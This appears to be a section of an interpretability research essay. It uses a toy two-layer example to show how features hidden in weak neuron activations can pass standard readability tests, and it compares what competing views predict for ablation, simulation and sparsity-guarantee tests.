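Two imaginary layers each have 1,000 neurons. In both, every neuron has its own feature, which appears on one token in 1,000 and makes the neuron output 1. Each neuron also outputs 0.2 on about one token in 2,000 where its own feature is absent.

In the first layer, the weak activations are independent noise that later layers don't use, so a list of the 1,000 features describes the layer completely.

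In the second layer, the weak activations carry 200 more features. Each of these hidden features appears on one token in 10,000 and raises 25 neurons by 0.2, so its direction has length 1. Each neuron takes part in five hidden features. A later neuron detects a hidden feature by multiplying each of the 25 activations by 0.2 and adding the results. The total is 1 when the feature is present, and the later neuron fires if the total exceeds 0.7. A false alarm would require strong activations from four of the 25 neurons at once, which is extremely rare.

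Suppose that removing any feature raises the loss by 1 nat on every token where that feature is present, and that researchers describe each neuron by its strongest activations. Then all the neurons in both layers are readable by the usual test.

| Test | Complete account | Hidden features |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20 examples that fit the description | 100% | 100% |
| Weak activations that fit the description | 0% | 0% |
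| Correct predictions of strong firing or silence | 100% | 100% |
| Random directions with a readable top 20 | Almost none | Almost none |
| Damage undone by simulating one removed neuron | 100% | 100% |
| Damage undone by simulating all 1,000 neurons | 100% | 98% |
| Rise in average loss without leftovers | 0 | 0.02 nats |
| Largest rise on any one rare subject | 0 | 1 nat |

The first five tests give the same result for both layers. Simulating one neuron works perfectly even in the second layer, because removing that neuron's share lowers a hidden feature's total only from 1 to 0.96. Simulating every neuron restores the 1,000 ordinary features but not the 200 hidden ones. Losing the ordinary features would raise the loss by 1 nat on average, and losing the hidden ones by only 0.02, so the simulation still undoes about 98% of the damage. In a real model, nobody would notice the missing 2%,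 because Tigges and colleagues' simulations of single neurons left 27% of the damage in place, and small errors in strength could account for much more than 2%.

Only the last test separates the layers clearly. Suppose researchers choose 50 rare subjects and collect 100 relevant tokens for each. If the change in loss varies between tokens with a standard deviation of 1 nat, the average for a subject has a standard error of 0.1 nats, so a rise of 1 nat would be obvious. Smaller rises are harder to judge because, with 50 subjects, chance alone would make two or three of them significant at the 5% level, much as happened with the salmon. Requiring significance at the 0.1% level for each subject keeps the overall risk of a false alarm to about 5%. The test can still miss hidden features if none of the 50 subjects involves one.

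Weak activations can also reveal hidden features before anyone removes them. In the second layer, each of a neuron's five hidden features accounts for a fifth of its weak activations, so someone who read 100 of them would find about 20 examples of each feature. Two neurons that share a hidden feature are weakly active together on about 100 tokens in a million, whereas independent noise would make them coincide on only one token in four million.

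Such coincidences don't prove that hidden features exist, however. If the residual stream is crowded, as Linsefors expects, one interfering direction can disturb many neurons at once, and their noise will coincide even though later layers don't use it. Researchers can use coincidences to decide where to look, then remove the leftovers to test whether the network depends on them.

Researchers can plant features in a network to learn how much to trust a search that finds nothing. Suppose they plant 50 spread-out features in each layer, and their method finds 45 in each. If it also finds 180 unplanted features in the second layer, the true number of unplanted features there is probably about 200. If it finds no unplanted features in the first layer, there are probably none, since a method that misses one feature in ten would miss both of two features only about 1% of the time. This assumes that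 unplanted features are as easy to find as planted ones. A method that found none of the planted features would also find no unplanted ones in either layer, so its results wouldn't show whether any exist.

### What the main positions predict

The main positions predict different results for some of these tests. The table below compares the two-tier view from the SoLU experiment, the strongest form of the dictionary view ("mostly hidden"), Cammarata's view ("readable all along") and Linsefors's view ("only between layers"). Nobody has published a full set of predictions for any of these views, so several entries are inferences from the general arguments.

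| Test | Two tiers | Mostly hidden | Readable all along | Only between layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample the whole range | Clear at the top, unrelated themes below | Few clear neurons at any level | Clear at the top, related themes below | Clear at the top, noise below |
| Predict silence | Good for strong firing only | Poor for most neurons | Good, with mistakes on related text | Good for strong firing only |
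| Compare with random directions | Neurons clearer at the top | Neurons little clearer | Neurons much clearer | Neurons much clearer |
| Replace one neuron by its description | Most damage undone | Little damage undone | Most damage undone | Most damage undone |
| Remove all leftovers | Large rise on some rare subjects | Large rise on many subjects | Small rise, mostly lost nuance | No rise, or a slight improvement |
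| Teach the network a rare feature | Spreads over weak activations | Joins a shared combination of neurons | Goes to neurons for related things | Goes to a few neurons with clear roles |

The comparison with an untrained network is left out because all four positions predict that training makes a difference. Three of them also make the same prediction about replacing one neuron. The high simulation scores of 2026 therefore count against the fourth, the "mostly hidden" view, but hardly help to choose among the other three.

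Removing the leftovers is the most informative test because the positions imply different results. The published ablations removed activations by size, and their reported results are mainly average loss, so they don't show which position is right. Teaching the network a rare feature is the next most informative test. Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning reuses existing functions, which fits the "readable all along" view best. But fine-tuning is brief compared with a model's first training, and may leave little opportunity for new functions to form.

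### Guarantees and regularities

All of these tests show only how a network behaved on the inputs that researchers tried. If a neuron's description has no exceptions in a million random tokens, the true rate of exceptions is probably below three in a million, because with a higher rate the chance of seeing none would be less than 5%. That is impressive for one neuron, but a billion similar tokens could still contain up to 3,000 exceptions.

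The limit also applies only to text like that in the sample. The date pattern that Bolukbasi and colleagues saw in Wikipedia passages could have held in every one of them and still not held in Quora text. Random sampling gives no limit for text written to make a model misbehave.

A network's architecture can guarantee a property for every possible input. The sparse transformer of Korznikov and colleagues, for example, never has more than eight active neurons per layer. The hidden features in the imaginary layer could not work under that limit, because only eight of the 25 weak activations would remain and a feature's total would fall from 1 to 0.32, well below the threshold of 0.7.

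If a pattern of activations has length 1 and involves at most eight neurons, at least one of them must have an activation of 0.35 or more. Researchers looking for hidden features of that length can therefore ignore anything weaker, which makes the search much easier. A later layer with large weights could still respond to a shorter pattern, so a full guarantee would also need a limit on those weights.

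Such a design doesn't guarantee that a person can describe the neurons. Three neurons could jointly represent "social security" and each respond to many unrelated phrases without breaking the limit of eight. Even if short descriptions fit the neurons' activations on some text, they might not fit on other text, so researchers have to check them on as many kinds of text as they can.

The guarantee must also apply to the values that later layers receive. SoLU's suppression of weak activations fails this condition because a LayerNorm follows it.
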